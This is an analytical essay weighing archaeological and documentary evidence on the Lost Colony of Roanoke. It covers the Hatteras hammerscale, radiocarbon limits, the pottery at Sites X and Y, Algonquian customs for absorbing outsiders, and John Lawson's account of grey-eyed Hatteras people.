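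A European object is good evidence that colonists lived where it was found only if it dates securely to between about 1587 and 1610 and is unlikely to have arrived in any other way. After 1610, the English at Jamestown were an obvious source of European goods. Before then, Native people could have got them by trade, from shipwrecks or from Lane's men. They could also have taken them from Roanoke after the colonists left, since White found iron bars lying there and buried chests that had been dug up.

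Few finds are both easy to date and unlikely to have been traded or given away. Coins, weapons and jewellery are often the easiest objects to date, but people also trade them, keep them for decades and pass them on. Nails, waste and broken cooking pots are less likely to have been gifts, but their styles changed slowly. Ivor Noel Hume, an archaeologist who dug on Roanoke Island in the 1990s, said he could not tell an object of 1590 from one of 1630. Lawler (2015), in *We Finally Have Clues to How the Lost Roanoke Colony Vanished*, quotes him as asking, "Did someone keep something for six weeks or six years?"

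### The ring, the sword and the slate

A hurricane in 1993 exposed large amounts of Native pottery at Cape Creek, and archaeologists from East Carolina University began digging there. In 1998 they found a signet ring engraved with a prancing lion or horse. They thought it was gold, and researchers linked it to the Kendall family because of the design. A Master Kendall had served in Lane's company, so even a correct match would have connected the ring to Lane's colony rather than the lost one.

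Charles Ewen, an archaeologist at East Carolina University, had the ring tested by X-ray fluorescence, which identifies the elements in an object, and it turned out to be brass. "There's no gold at all," he told Smithsonian Magazine in 2017. Ewen's article *All that Glitters* (2019) also rejected the connection with the Kendalls. A brass ring could still have belonged to a colonist, but it need not have been a wealthy English person's, and cheap metal ornaments were common trade goods. The ring also lay among objects from the mid-seventeenth century.

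Horton's digs have produced a much larger collection. It includes part of the hilt of a rapier (a gentleman's light sword), a gun barrel, lead shot, German counting tokens and a small piece of writing slate with a lead pencil. Horton also listed nautical fittings, small cannonballs and wine glasses in an interview with Fox News. The cannonballs could have belonged to the colonists, because the small cannon White had left on Roanoke were gone when he returned. But many English ships carried small guns, and Horton mentioned the cannonballs while describing life on the island in the seventeenth century.

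The slate is the hardest of these objects to explain by trade. It has a tiny letter M in one corner, and Horton argues that its owner could read and write and that it would have been useless as a trade good. He has suggested that White used it for sketching. But Brett Riggs, an archaeologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, warned Lawler that Native people quickly collected anything useful that Europeans left behind. Even bottle glass was valuable for making arrowheads, and Horton's team found an arrowhead made of English glass at Cape Creek. Someone could have picked up a flat piece of slate for a similar reason. The slate could also have belonged to one of the literate Englishmen who lived in Virginia from 1607 onward.

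The main problem is the date of the soil around these objects. Horton told Lawler that the rapier hilt and gun parts came from deposits of the mid- to late seventeenth century. "It's deeply problematic that this stuff turns up two generations later," Horton said. Most of the objects that look Elizabethan lay among glass beads and broken pottery from more than half a century after White's last voyage. During one visit, Lawler saw the team find a weight for checking coins, made in Antwerp in 1648.

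Horton suggests that the colonists' children and grandchildren kept the older objects as heirlooms. This is possible, since people sometimes keep swords for sixty years. But a Virginia trader could also have sold the Croatoan an old sword in 1650, and it would have ended up in the same layer. Some members of Horton's team suspect that the objects came through trade with later English settlements.

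The whole collection could help decide between these explanations. If the colonists brought the older objects and Virginians brought the rest, the collection should include many objects from the 1580s, few from the next two or three decades, and then a second group from the years of regular trade. If everything came through trade, the dates should be spread more evenly, with some old objects mixed in. Checking this requires a full list of the finds and the layer each came from.

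According to Lawler, a large copper ingot, a long iron bar and some German stoneware came from what seem to be earlier levels, dating to the late sixteenth century. Horton thinks they may be signs of European metalworking. They are better evidence than the rapier because their dates do not depend on the heirloom theory, but they do not show that a colonist lived there. Copper was the metal that Native people most wanted from the English, and the iron bar could have come from the abandoned settlement.

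Horton also reports that animal bones in the rubbish heaps change abruptly from mostly fish and turtles to mostly deer and birds. He thinks the colonists may have supplied guns. But the Croatoan could already kill deer with bows, and English traders' later demand for deerskins would have given them a reason to hunt more. The mix of bones could also depend on the season in which people used each heap.

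Luccketti contrasts Cape Creek, where many of the objects are obvious trade goods, with Site X, where he sees none. Members of Horton's team do not deny the trade. *Discoveries in Hatteras* (Goudge 2016), a conference paper on the dig, describes Cape Creek as a major Croatoan town and trade hub. European goods would have reached the town whether or not colonists lived there.

### The hammerscale

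Horton and Dawson's best evidence is hammerscale, the small flakes of oxide that form on heated iron and break off when a smith hammers it. WHRO's *New artifacts on Hatteras point to the real fate* (January 2025) reported that archaeologists had found "buckets" of it on Hatteras Island. Horton told Live Science that it came from a pit beneath a thick shell midden (a heap of discarded shells) that contained almost no European material.

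Horton argues that nobody trades hammerscale, so someone must have worked hot iron on or near the spot. Because the Croatoan are not known to have forged iron, he concludes that English people did the work, perhaps making nails for houses or ships. The midden sealed the pit, so the flakes are older than the shells on top of them. This is a much better context than the rapier's. A concentrated deposit of scale is also unlikely to have worked its way down through loose sand, as a single small object can.

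Ewen is not persuaded. He told Live Science that he wanted to see a hearth and could not judge the context without a report. He also suggested that Native people might have reworked the colonists' iron, or that the scale was waste left by sailors who stopped there in the sixteenth century.

The lack of a hearth is fairly weak evidence against smithing at the site. A smith can work at a simple fire on the ground, and wind, water or later digging could have destroyed the traces. People also often dump waste away from where they work. But without a hearth, it is easier to mistake flakes of rust or dark grains of beach sand, which can also be magnetic, for smithing waste. A laboratory should therefore examine the material under a microscope before anyone relies on the quantity.

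Ewen's point about Native reuse is more serious. Barlowe reported in 1584 that people on this coast had pulled nails and spikes from a wrecked European ship some twenty years earlier and made their best tools from them. They could have done much of that work by cold hammering and grinding, which produce no hammerscale. But the Croatoan did not need a blacksmith's training to discover that hot iron is easier to bend. An ordinary wood fire can heat a nail until it glows, and hammering it then would shed some scale.

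The shape of the pieces could help show who worked the iron. Ordinary hammering produces mostly flat flakes. Tiny hollow spheres are more common when a smith welds iron, because welding squeezes out molten droplets. Welding takes more heat and skill than straightening a nail, so large numbers of spheres would make an English smith much more likely.

The weight of the scale also matters, because "buckets" could mean very different amounts. A bucket of sand with a few flakes in it might come from one afternoon's work, but a ten-litre bucket of pure hammerscale might weigh about 20 kilograms. If a smith lost a tenth of the iron as scale, which is probably a generous estimate, that bucket would represent 200 kilograms of worked iron, far more than reshaping a few nails from a wreck would involve.

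Even if an Englishman did the forging, he may not have belonged to the 1587 colony. Two parties of Englishmen had already stayed on Croatoan, one in 1585 and Stafford's in 1586. Lane's expedition also included metalworkers. The National Park Service describes the remains of a workshop on Roanoke Island that Joachim Gans, a German metallurgist, and Thomas Harriot used in 1585–86. Gans was there to test ores, and nobody has shown that he went to Croatoan, but the company had the tools and skills to repair iron.

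Ships' crews also needed to make repairs. There was an inlet near Cape Creek in the 1580s, so small vessels could have reached the sound side of the island. A large amount of hammerscale in several layers would make a short visit by soldiers or sailors less likely, but Horton's published statements do not establish how long the forging went on. The hammerscale is therefore good evidence that someone forged iron at Cape Creek and fair evidence that the smith was European, but it does not yet show whether the smith was a colonist or one of the other Englishmen who stayed there.

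### The radiocarbon dates

Horton told Fox News that the hammerscale lay under layers "that we know date to the late 16th or early 17th century". Live Science reported that radiocarbon dating of the soil layer also fitted the period of the Lost Colony. In June 2026 Dawson announced that the team had received four more dates from a laboratory in California. "All of them were from the 1580s," he said (Broadway 2026, *Carbon dating results give weight to “lost” colony evidence*, WAVY).

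Radiocarbon dating cannot give such a precise answer for a single sample from this period. Plants take in a small amount of radioactive carbon-14 from the air, and animals get it from their food. After they die, the carbon-14 slowly decays. A laboratory measures how much remains and calculates a radiocarbon age, counted back from 1950. Because the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied over time, researchers then calibrate the result, converting it into calendar years using tree rings of known date.

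Suppose a deer bone contains 96.1 per cent of the standard modern level of carbon-14. Its radiocarbon age is −8,033 × ln(0.961), or about 320 years, with a typical measurement error of 30 years either way. Subtracting 320 from 1950 gives an uncalibrated date of 1630. Calibrating the age with IntCal20, the standard curve for the Northern Hemisphere, gives a range of about 1480 to 1645, with 95 per cent probability.

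The range is so wide because the calibration curve is almost flat from about 1480 to 1640, when changes in the amount of carbon-14 in the air roughly cancelled out the effect of decay. Deer that died in 1530, 1587 and 1635 can all give nearly the same reading. If the probability were spread evenly across the 165 years in the example, only about 6 per cent would fall in the 1580s and about 15 per cent between 1587 and 1610. The real distribution is uneven, but not enough to pick out a decade.

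Having four samples does not solve the problem. If they all came from animals that died in the same year, averaging them would cut the error from 30 years to 15, but the calibration curve passes through the same radiocarbon age more than once, so the result would still match several periods. The samples may also come from different years. Dawson's statement can reasonably mean that the 1580s fall within each sample's date range, but that would also be true of many samples from the 1530s or 1620s. Neither Broadway nor Public Radio East, which interviewed Dawson later that month, gave the laboratory's ages or error ranges.

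The most striking find in the announcement is a deer jaw with a musket ball in it. Dawson described the ball as an iron core covered in lead, and said the iron had rusted and grown around the lead. A laboratory can't radiocarbon-date the ball, but it can date the jaw, which avoids the problem of heirlooms. An old gun could have lain in a house for sixty years, but the ball was almost certainly fired during the deer's life, so the date of the bone is close to the date of the shot.

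The dates could therefore be useful if they exclude the later seventeenth century. The calibration curve falls steeply after about 1650, so a deer killed in 1680 would give a radiocarbon age well below 250 years. A result near 320 years would show that someone was firing a gun on or near Hatteras before most of the known English trade in the region. It could not show whether the shooter was one of Stafford's men hunting deer there in 1586, a colonist, a Croatoan with a colonist's gun, or someone with a gun from Jamestown in the 1620s.

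Broadway also reports a dress hook, a small metal clothes fastener, which Dawson takes as a sign that women from the colony were there. Lane's company had no women, so a securely dated woman's possession would be important evidence. But the English also gave away small, shiny metal objects of this sort. In 1584 Granganimeo traded for a tin dish and hung it round his neck. The hook would be more convincing evidence if it came from a grave or lay with other parts of an English woman's clothing.

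More tests would help a great deal, though Dawson said there was "no need to do that expensive test again". If the team dated several samples from layers whose order it knew, it could use that order to narrow the date ranges, since a lower layer must be older than one above it. It would also need to choose the samples carefully, because charcoal from the centre of an old tree can be a century older than the fire that burned it. Shells and the bones of fish-eating people also appear too old, because seawater contains less carbon-14 than the air.

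Horton told Live Science in 2025 that digging at the site was largely complete and that he planned to publish. So far his team has released conference papers and interviews, but no full excavation report. The abstract of one paper, *Exploring 'Whiteness' on Hatteras Island, NC, 1587-1710* (Horton 2024), describes layers from the sixteenth century to the early eighteenth that trace the colonists' absorption through changes in diet, weapons, buildings and dress. This interpretation assumes that the colonists were there. *Lost Not Found* (Saski 2024), a thesis that Ewen supervised, examined whether the colonists brought the European objects or the Croatoan acquired them as common trade goods.

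Other archaeologists need the report Ewen demands so that they can check whether the pit was sealed and whether any later material got into it. The report would have to include drawings of the layers, the exact position of each object, the weight of the hammerscale and the original radiocarbon measurements. Without these, the best evidence from Cape Creek depends on the excavators' descriptions.

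### The pottery at Sites X and Y

The First Colony Foundation's finds look like household goods, but they come from poor archaeological contexts. Luccketti and Swindell first investigated the area in 2006, before anyone had looked under the patch on White's map. At Mettaquem they eventually found about 275 pounds of Native pottery. Later digs at Site X produced about two dozen pieces of English pottery, from only three or four pots. In January 2020 the Foundation dug at Site Y and found more European pottery, in greater variety, including German, French and Spanish pieces.

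Most of the English pieces from Site X are Border ware, a plain, often green-glazed pottery from the boundary of Surrey and Hampshire. Luccketti concludes from its plainness that English people used these pots and left them where they broke. "If it was a pretty object, then the Indians might collect it," he told Lawler. But a glazed bowl is useful as well as decorative, and Riggs's point about salvage applies here too. People from Mettaquem could have taken pots from the empty houses on Roanoke and carried them up the sound by canoe.

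Luccketti's argument for the date depends on proportions. Border ware made up a large share of the pottery at early English settlements such as Jamestown, but that share fell quickly, and the ware was fairly rare by the time English settlers came to the Site X area, around 1660. At Site X, Border ware is common and pottery typical of the later seventeenth century is absent. This argument would be strong if the site had produced hundreds of pots, but with only three or four, one household's taste or one trader's stock could account for the pattern. Archaeologists have also found a Border ware pot from the late seventeenth century across the water at Edenton.

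The other finds at Site X are suggestive but few. They include a metal hook, possibly used to stretch hides or a tent, a buckle, a lead seal and an aglet (a small copper tube that protected the end of a lace). The English largely replaced aglets with hooks and eyes in the first half of the seventeenth century, so an aglet may be a sign of early contact. But excavators have also found aglets on Roanoke Island and at Cape Creek, so an aglet can't show which site had English residents.

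The best argument that colonists lived at Sites X and Y is that excavators found no English clay tobacco pipes at either. Raleigh had made smoking fashionable in England, and by the early 1600s English traders nearly always carried slender, small-bowled clay pipes. Any colonists who smoked in the 1580s and 1590s would have used Native pipes. Jacqui Pearce, a pottery specialist at the Museum of London, told Lawler that the absence of English pipes was significant. The sample from Site X is so small that the absence could easily be chance, but it means more at Site Y, where there was more pottery. The same reasoning counts against an early date for much of the Cape Creek material, since Lawler lists clay pipes among the finds there, alongside the slate and the German token.

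The obvious alternative is that the pots belonged to Nathaniel Batts, a fur trader from Virginia. A carpenter built a house for him at the western end of Albemarle Sound in about 1655, and it appears on a map of 1657. Pearce thinks this collection of pots is unlikely to date from after 1650, but Batts could easily have brought pots that were five or ten years old. The lack of pipes is a better reason to doubt that he left the pots, because a trader would almost certainly have had pipes to use and to sell.

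Lane's expedition is a less likely source. His men may have left a pot or two on their way up the sound, but they had little reason to carry the variety of kitchen pottery found at Site Y. Pearce says only that the pottery could be late sixteenth-century and could have belonged to the colonists.

Nobody has found an Elizabethan house, cellar or rubbish pit at either site. Later farmers and enslaved Africans mixed objects from different centuries when they ploughed the soil. Henry Wright, an archaeologist at the University of Michigan, told Lawler that the Foundation needed sixteenth-century objects from a sealed layer. Ewen thought its members were trying to prove their theory when they should have been trying to disprove it. But William Kelso, who led the excavation of the fort at Jamestown, said that the finds solved the mystery. Luccketti himself had been more cautious in late 2017, when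 he told Lawler that Site X "remains a bit of an enigma".

The two teams' evidence has different weaknesses. The pots at Sites X and Y seem more likely than most of the Cape Creek objects to have belonged to residents, but they were not found in a sealed context. The hammerscale came from one, if Horton's description is right, but several groups of people could have produced it. Both collections can still be explained without English residents between 1587 and 1610.

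### Fort Raleigh and the missing settlement

Archaeologists could more easily tell where the objects came from if they knew exactly what the colonists owned. The best evidence would be the settlement they left, but nobody has found it. According to American Heritage's *Archaeologists at Roanoke Unearth New Clues*, decades of digging at Fort Raleigh, the national historic site on the north end of Roanoke Island, had failed to locate either the palisade of 1585 or the houses of 1587. Some experts concluded that the sea had carried everything away, but finds in 2008 and 2009 suggested that important remains might survive.

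The First Colony Foundation began digging at Fort Raleigh again in November 2026. The team is working along the Thomas Hariot Trail and following up the discoveries of 2008–2010 (Weston, 2026, *Visitors to Fort Raleigh National Historic Site will have a chance*). *First Colony Foundation to conduct an archeological dig at Fort Raleigh* (Outer Banks Voice, 2026) invited the public to watch, weather permitting. Archaeologists had already found a copper necklace near the trail (National Park Service, *Archeology*).

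The dig could help even if it does not reveal where the colonists went. Most of the well-understood remains at Fort Raleigh belong to Lane's company, including the workshop that the Foundation investigated again in 2021. If the team finds houses from 1587, it can compare the colonists' pottery, nails and clothes fasteners with those from Cape Creek and Sites X and Y. The two groups' remains may be hard to tell apart, however, because they lived in the same place only a year apart and the 1587 colonists repaired and reused Lane's houses.

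Much of the evidence may be under water. Roanoke Island's north shore retreated by an average of nearly eight feet a year between 1851 and 1970. At that rate, the sea would have taken roughly another 2,000 feet between 1587 and 1851. The earlier rate may have been much lower, so this figure only illustrates how a settlement some distance from the beach could have disappeared. Farming and utility trenches have disturbed the soil on the remaining land. Archaeologists could therefore learn little from an unsuccessful search at Fort Raleigh about how the colonists lived or what they took with them.

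### Finds that would separate residents from trade

A grave would be much better evidence than another sword or bowl. Ewen told Live Science that sixteenth-century European burials containing European belongings that were not trade goods might solve the mystery. The English normally buried people singly, stretched out on their backs with their heads to the west. The Carolina Algonquians often placed the bones of many people in a communal grave. An English-style burial at Cape Creek or near Mettaquem would show that English people had conducted it, or at least that someone there remembered English burial customs.

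The most useful find would be the grave of a woman who grew up in England and died before about 1650. She would almost certainly have come from White's colony, because Lane's company, the 1585 landing party and the crews of passing ships were men, and English families did not begin to settle this part of North Carolina until after 1650. Radiocarbon dating cannot distinguish 1590 from 1630, but it can usually distinguish both from 1680, which would be enough here.

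A colonist's teeth could show where she grew up. Tooth enamel forms in childhood and preserves chemical traces of the local water and food, which differ between England and the Carolina coast. Bone renews itself slowly throughout life, so a woman raised on English wheat who then ate maize for years would have a different carbon signature in her bones than in her teeth. That difference would be evidence that she had survived for a long time, which no object from Cape Creek can provide. The same tests could identify an English-born person in an Algonquian communal grave, where archaeologists would otherwise have no reason to suspect one. Genetic tests could add further evidence, but any study of such remains would first need the agreement of descendant communities.

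A building could also settle the question, especially if some of its timber survived. Tree rings can show the exact year a tree was felled, if the outermost ring survives and the sample has enough rings to match. An English-style house on Hatteras with a post from a tree felled in 1588 or 1589 would rule out both Lane's men and the Jamestown traders. Wet ground near the sound or Salmon Creek is the best place to look, because wood rots quickly in dry sand.

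Small objects could still help distinguish residents from trade if they came from a sealed pit. The German counting tokens often carry their maker's name, and Hans Krauwinckel II of Nuremberg, who made many of them, became a master only in 1586. Lane's men had left England the year before, so they could not have brought one of his. The tokens were also common at Jamestown, so one from ploughed soil would be weak evidence of residents. One from a pit that also contained hammerscale and broken English kitchen pottery, but no tobacco pipes, would be far harder to explain by trade.

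## How an Algonquian town took in outsiders

An English grave at Cape Creek would show that a colonist had lived among the Croatoan, but not on what terms. An outsider in an Algonquian town could be a guest, an ally under the chief's protection, an adopted relative, a husband or wife, or a captive who worked for others. Adoption or marriage could make a newcomer a member of the host society, while a guest or ally could remain a foreigner even after living beside the town for years.

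Nobody recorded how the Croatoan treated foreigners who stayed. Barlowe and Harriot described the Croatoan's neighbours in the 1580s, and the English at Jamestown wrote much more about the Powhatan after 1607. The anthropologist Helen Rountree studied the Virginia peoples for decades before co-writing *Manteo's World*, a book about the Carolina coast, with Wesley Taukchiray. She found that the peoples of the two areas made their living in the same way and had similar attitudes to family and children, according to The Smithfield Times' *Local author writes new book on N.C. tribes* (2021). Powhatan customs are therefore a reasonable guide to Croatoan households, but a poorer one to Croatoan politics, because the Powhatan leader Wahunsenacawh ruled about thirty chiefdoms and the Croatoan may have had only a town or two.

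### The town and its chief

Harriot wrote that towns near the sea were few and small, some with ten or twelve houses, some with twenty, and the largest he saw with thirty. The houses were frames of bent poles covered with bark or mats, mostly twelve to twenty-four yards long. If 200 people lived in a town of twenty houses, each house held ten. At that rate, 115 colonists would have needed about a dozen more houses, which would have made them a second settlement next to the first.

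People also moved during the year. *Weapemeoc Shores* (Petrey 2014) places the permanent villages of the Weapemeoc on the north shore of Albemarle Sound and their seasonal ones upriver and on the Outer Banks. If the Croatoan did something similar, newcomers would have had to learn where to live at different times of the year, as well as new skills.

A newcomer's position depended first on the weroance, or chief. When Barlowe's party gave presents to four of the men with Granganimeo, the chief's brother, Granganimeo put all the presents in his own basket and made signs that the men were his servants. While he was present, only he and other high-ranking men, who wore copper on their heads, could trade. In the text transcribed by East Carolina University, Barlowe wrote that he thought no people in the world respected their rulers more. He had watched them for only a few weeks and did not know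 their language, but he wrote that Manteo and Wanchese later confirmed his impression. Harriot reported that thieves and other offenders faced beating, loss of goods or death. Colonists living under such a chief would probably have had to let him control their trade and judge their quarrels.

Rank and belonging also came through relatives. In *The First American Defectors*, a thesis on runaways from Jamestown, Callaway (2009) writes that the office of chief passed through the mother's line among the Powhatan. Callaway also cites James Axtell, a historian of English captives, for the general rule that Native societies did not welcome unattached people, so an outsider had to become somebody's relative. If the Croatoan had the same customs, Manteo's mother and her family could have helped the colonists more than the title of lord that the English had given him.

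Powhatan men hunted and fought, while women grew and cooked the food and dressed the skins. The Carolina evidence only partly fits this division. Barlowe saw a man fishing and others coming home from the hunt, but Harriot described men and women breaking the ground before planting, the men with long-handled tools and the women with short ones. An English farmer could have helped break the ground, but he would have been much less useful for hunting or trapping fish.

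### From guest to relative

The best evidence from this coast concerns the treatment of guests. In 1584 Barlowe and seven men reached a palisaded village of nine houses on Roanoke Island while Granganimeo was away. His wife had her people carry the English ashore, and the women washed their clothes and feet and fed them venison, fish and melons. When two or three hunters came in with bows, the English reached for their weapons. She ordered her men to break the bows and beat the hunters out of the gate. The English still insisted on sleeping in their boat, so she sent mats to keep off the rain and a group of men and women to sit on the bank all night, perhaps to guard the visitors or to keep watch on them. A high-ranking host could protect strangers even against her own people, but Barlowe's party were her guests for only one evening.

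Wingina gave Lane's company a longer-lasting place as allies. Oberg notes that they settled on Roanoke with Wingina's permission, and Wingina fed them until he withdrew his support in the spring of 1586. The clearest offer of this kind comes from Virginia, where Smith wrote in 1608 that Wahunsenacawh wanted the English to move to Capahowasic, nearer his seat, where he would feed and protect them in return for metal goods. Callaway and several other scholars think that the ceremonies during Smith's captivity made him a relative of Wahunsenacawh and a subordinate chief, with the English as his people. The ritual is uncertain, because Smith did not mention Pocahontas saving him from execution until 1624. The offer is easier to believe and is the closest parallel to what a Croatoan chief might have proposed to a large group. Colonists who accepted such terms could have kept their families, language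 and leaders for some time.

Marriage would have brought individual colonists further into the town. A Powhatan husband had to provide for his wife, who could leave him if he failed, so an Englishman who could not hunt was a poor match. But a foreign husband could be useful in other ways. In the eighteenth century the Creeks, who lived farther south, were eager to marry women to English traders. Such a marriage gave the trader protectors in his wife's clan and her town a supply of goods.

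No source records a marriage between a Roanoke colonist and a Carolina Algonquian. Harriot wrote that local people noticed that Lane's men had no women with them and showed no interest in the local women. The first recorded marriage between a Jamestown colonist and a Powhatan was that of John Rolfe and Pocahontas in 1614, seven years after the English landed. Croatoan would also have had few women for the colonists to marry. A town of 200 might have had about fifty grown women, most already married. White's list of colonists has about 87 men and only 17 women, so at least seventy of the men had no wife with them. Dawson's figure of 86 single men seems to include the husbands.

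Evidence that Native peoples adopted ordinary outsiders comes mainly from elsewhere in eastern North America, and mostly from later wars. Captors gave prisoners moccasins for the journey and fed them as well as they fed themselves. Some made prisoners run between two rows of people who beat them, a kind of ritual death, and then gave them the place of a dead relative. History News Network quotes Lowery's view that the peoples around Roanoke "probably made [the colonists] kin". This is a reasonable inference from how Native societies worked, but nobody recorded such an adoption on the Carolina coast.

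Barlowe heard that during a war between the Secotan and a chief called Piemacum, one side invited the other to a feast, killed the men and kept the women and children. He did not make clear which side was the host or say what happened to the captives. The copper-working survivors in Strachey's history might have been captives of this kind, although four of the seven were grown men.

### Castaways and captives who stayed

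The people of this coast had helped shipwrecked Europeans before. Barlowe heard that a ship had been lost near Secotan in about 1558 and that local people had kept some of the survivors alive. The castaways spent about three weeks on Wococon, an uninhabited outer island. With help from Secotan, they fastened two local boats together, put up masts, made sails from their shirts and left with what food they could get. The boats were later found washed up on a nearby island. The hosts in this story helped the strangers leave rather than absorbing them, and the castaways evidently preferred a very dangerous voyage to staying. However, they had waited only a few weeks, while White's colonists waited for years.

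Gonzalo Guerrero, a Spanish sailor, drifted to the coast of Yucatán with a party of shipwreck survivors in 1511. The Maya killed some of them and others died, and when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 he could find only two still living. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a cleric who had worked as a servant, gladly rejoined the Spaniards, but Guerrero refused. According to Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier with Cortés, Guerrero said that he had a wife and three children, that his face was tattooed and his ears pierced, and that the Maya made him a captain in wartime. Díaz wrote decades later, and Guerrero left no account of his own. The comparison is still useful because both men had been there for eight years, but only Guerrero had a family and a position to lose.

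The usual evidence that Native societies absorbed Europeans easily is the number of English captives who refused to go home. Axtell found that their captors were best at absorbing children, people who married in, and people with little political voice in their own communities. Vaughan and Richter, in *Crossing the Cultural Divide*, object that Axtell explained this pattern without first testing how common it was. They studied New England up to 1763 and concluded that the colonists probably won more converts than the Indians did, but they also found that Indian societies took in strangers far more thoroughly and willingly. They doubt that anyone past infancy ever completely loses a first culture.

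War captives are an imperfect comparison for the Roanoke colonists. Captors could separate captives from other English people and place them in families, but the colonists would have arrived together, with their own leaders, weapons and, in some cases, spouses. The two babies and nine boys on White's list of colonists were the most likely to become Croatoan, while an English couple living among other English couples would have had much less reason to change. One of the boys, George Howe, was probably the son of the George Howe killed in July 1587.

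### What the hosts stood to gain and lose

The Croatoan had good reasons to want English metal. Barlowe wrote that people on this coast would have given anything for swords, and that Granganimeo offered a large box of pearls as a pledge for armour and a sword. Harriot reported that they had no iron-edged tools of their own and did not know how to make them. If an English smith worked at Cape Creek, he could have been useful for years, but only while he had iron. Harriot knew of iron-bearing rock at two places, about 80 and 120 miles from the fort, but smelting it would have required a furnace. The colonists had left iron bars behind on Roanoke, which is odd if they expected to support themselves by forging.

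The English were also possible allies. Lauren McMillan, a professor at the University of Mary Washington, said in a New York Times article excerpted by History News Network that the region's peoples were each trying to use the English against the others. The 1584 account supports this: Manteo and Wanchese repeatedly urged the English to make a surprise attack on Piemacum's town and promised them plunder. Oberg, whose book *The Head in Edward Nugent's Hand* treats Roanoke as an Algonquian story, thinks Native peoples used the newcomers for their own purposes until they decided the colonists did more harm than good.

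A stranded colony would have become less valuable as its powder and trade goods ran out. Callaway argues that the Powhatan turned away most Jamestown runaways because men who could neither hunt nor supply goods had nothing to offer. Nicholas Canny, a historian whom Callaway cites, takes the opposite view, noting that Wahunsenacawh was reluctant to return deserters. Callaway makes an exception for Croatoan because he assumes that only a small party went there, including some women, with Manteo to speak for them. He also supposes that gathering seafood was easier to learn than hunting deer. That may be true of oysters, but Lane's men never learned to catch enough fish.

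Isolation could also have helped the colonists. No more English were arriving, so they had no home society to report to and would have been easier to trust. At Jamestown, by contrast, English boys who lived among the Powhatan learned the language and carried messages between the two sides. Kupperman, quoted in the magazine Comment, wrote that people always saw these boys as "potential betrayers".

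Feeding the colonists would have been the most obvious burden. The Croatoan would also have been sheltering the people who had killed Wingina, whose remaining followers lived across the sound. The size of the group was a danger too, because a town of 200 had perhaps forty or fifty fighting men, and the unmarried Englishmen would have outnumbered them. A chief who could give orders to a dozen foreigners would have had to negotiate with eighty. This is a strong reason to think the Croatoan would have split up a large group or kept it at a distance. Rountree told The Smithfield Times that the colonists would not have been "an easy bunch of guests to take in".

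Disease was potentially the greatest danger of taking in the English. Harriot wrote that within a few days of English visits in 1585–86, people in certain towns began dying quickly. About twenty died in some towns, forty or sixty in others, and 120 in one. In a town of 200, twenty deaths would have been a tenth of the population. The oldest people he spoke to could remember nothing like it, and no Englishman was known to have died of it. Harriot described too few symptoms to identify the disease. Some townspeople thought the English were shooting them with invisible bullets, and others predicted that more English would come to kill them and take their places.

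Harriot claimed the disease struck only towns that had plotted against the English. He believed God might be protecting Lane's company, so he may have been too quick to assume a plot wherever people died. But some of the company's allies drew the same conclusion and asked the English to make their own enemies die in the same way. The Croatoan may therefore have thought it safer to befriend the English than to refuse them.

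Neither Lane nor White mentioned an epidemic on Croatoan, although English parties had stayed there in both 1585 and 1586. If one broke out after 1587, the survivors would have had good reason to drive the colonists away. But they might also have needed people to replace the dead, a common motive for adoption elsewhere.

### Three generations

If a few dozen colonists did settle among the Croatoan, their English supplies would have run out, perhaps quickly. Harriot wrote that Lane's company had English food for only twenty days, lived on local food for the rest of its year and ran short of clothes. Only four of its 108 men died, so English people could live on the local diet as long as their neighbours were willing to provide it. By 1590 the colonists would have been eating mostly Croatoan food, and their clothes would have been wearing out. Lawler doubts that any of them still wore English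 clothes after twenty years, so he told Lucchesi that the men in European clothes whom the Jamestown settlers heard about were probably Spaniards from farther south.

The change of language is inferred from the make-up of the colony. The boys who arrived in 1587 would have grown up with both languages. Because single men far outnumbered single women, most of the children born to colonists in the 1590s would probably have had Croatoan mothers and learned Algonquian first. If the Croatoan traced descent through women, these children would also have belonged to their mothers' families from birth. This assumes only that some of the men found Croatoan wives, though no record shows that any did.

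It is harder to date when the colonists stopped answering to English leaders. White had left the colony in the hands of his assistants, whose power came from Raleigh's charter. According to Harriot, Raleigh had been granting settlers at least five hundred acres each, but an assistant on Croatoan could not deliver land or a passage home. The weroance could offer food and protection and settle quarrels. A dozen colonists might have accepted his authority within a year or two, while a large group in its own houses could have kept English leaders for a generation. No document or object shows whether or when the colonists gave up English leadership.

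By the 1640s, most of the colonists' adult descendants would have been grandchildren with at least one Croatoan parent and little practical use for English. They might still have owned a few English things, like the heirlooms Horton thinks he has found at Cape Creek. Without books, reading would have been harder to pass on than stories about ancestors. In 1701, people on Hatteras told John Lawson that some of their ancestors had been white and could read.

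## What descent, surnames and DNA can show

In *A New Voyage to Carolina* (1709), Lawson wrote that the Hatteras Indians told him "several of their Ancestors were white People, and could talk in a Book". He believed them because he often saw grey eyes among them and never among other Indians. He added that they were very proud of their "Affinity to the English". Writers usually date the conversation to 1701, but the passage has no date and Lawson spent eight years in North Carolina, so it could have taken place as late as 1708, 121 years after White left.

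### What Lawson's account is worth

Retellings often overstate the passage. Lawson's informants spoke of several white ancestors, but he did not record them naming Roanoke, Manteo or any colonist, and he made the connection to Roanoke himself. In the text that Coastal Carolina Indians reproduces, he listed some old English coins, a brass gun and a powder horn as traces of Raleigh's settlement on Roanoke, then offered the Hatteras people's statement as "farther Confirmation" of it. He thought that they had lived on Roanoke in the colonists' time, or often visited it. He did not mention the carved word there. If he had never heard of it, his informants' statement and White's narrative point to the same island independently.

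Lawson recorded the story more than a century after the colonists disappeared, but it need not have passed through many people. A Hatteras elder born in 1630 could have known, as a child, someone born to colonists in the 1590s. This makes Lawson's account much more credible than traditions that first appear in the nineteenth century.

The grey eyes are weaker evidence than Lawson thought. Hamilton McMillan, who used Lawson's passage to argue that the colonists had survived, noted that the English had seen auburn and chestnut hair among people on this coast when they first arrived in 1584. Other Europeans came later. Estes reports that a 1998 dig at Buxton found a workshop where Europeans and Native people made trade goods between 1650 and 1720, and that whalers may have worked nearby from 1663. According to American Heritage's *Scott Dawson*, Dawson's family traces its roots to Thomas Mueller,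 a Dutchman who survived a shipwreck on Hatteras in the 1600s and married a Croatoan woman. A young adult who met Lawson could just about have had a grandfather who traded there in the 1650s.

The Hatteras people also had a reason to stress kinship with the English, who were becoming their most powerful neighbours. Stories about Raleigh were circulating locally by then, so Lawson's informants may have learned some of their history from settlers. Estes counts one of these stories, about a ghost ship, as a Hatteras tradition.

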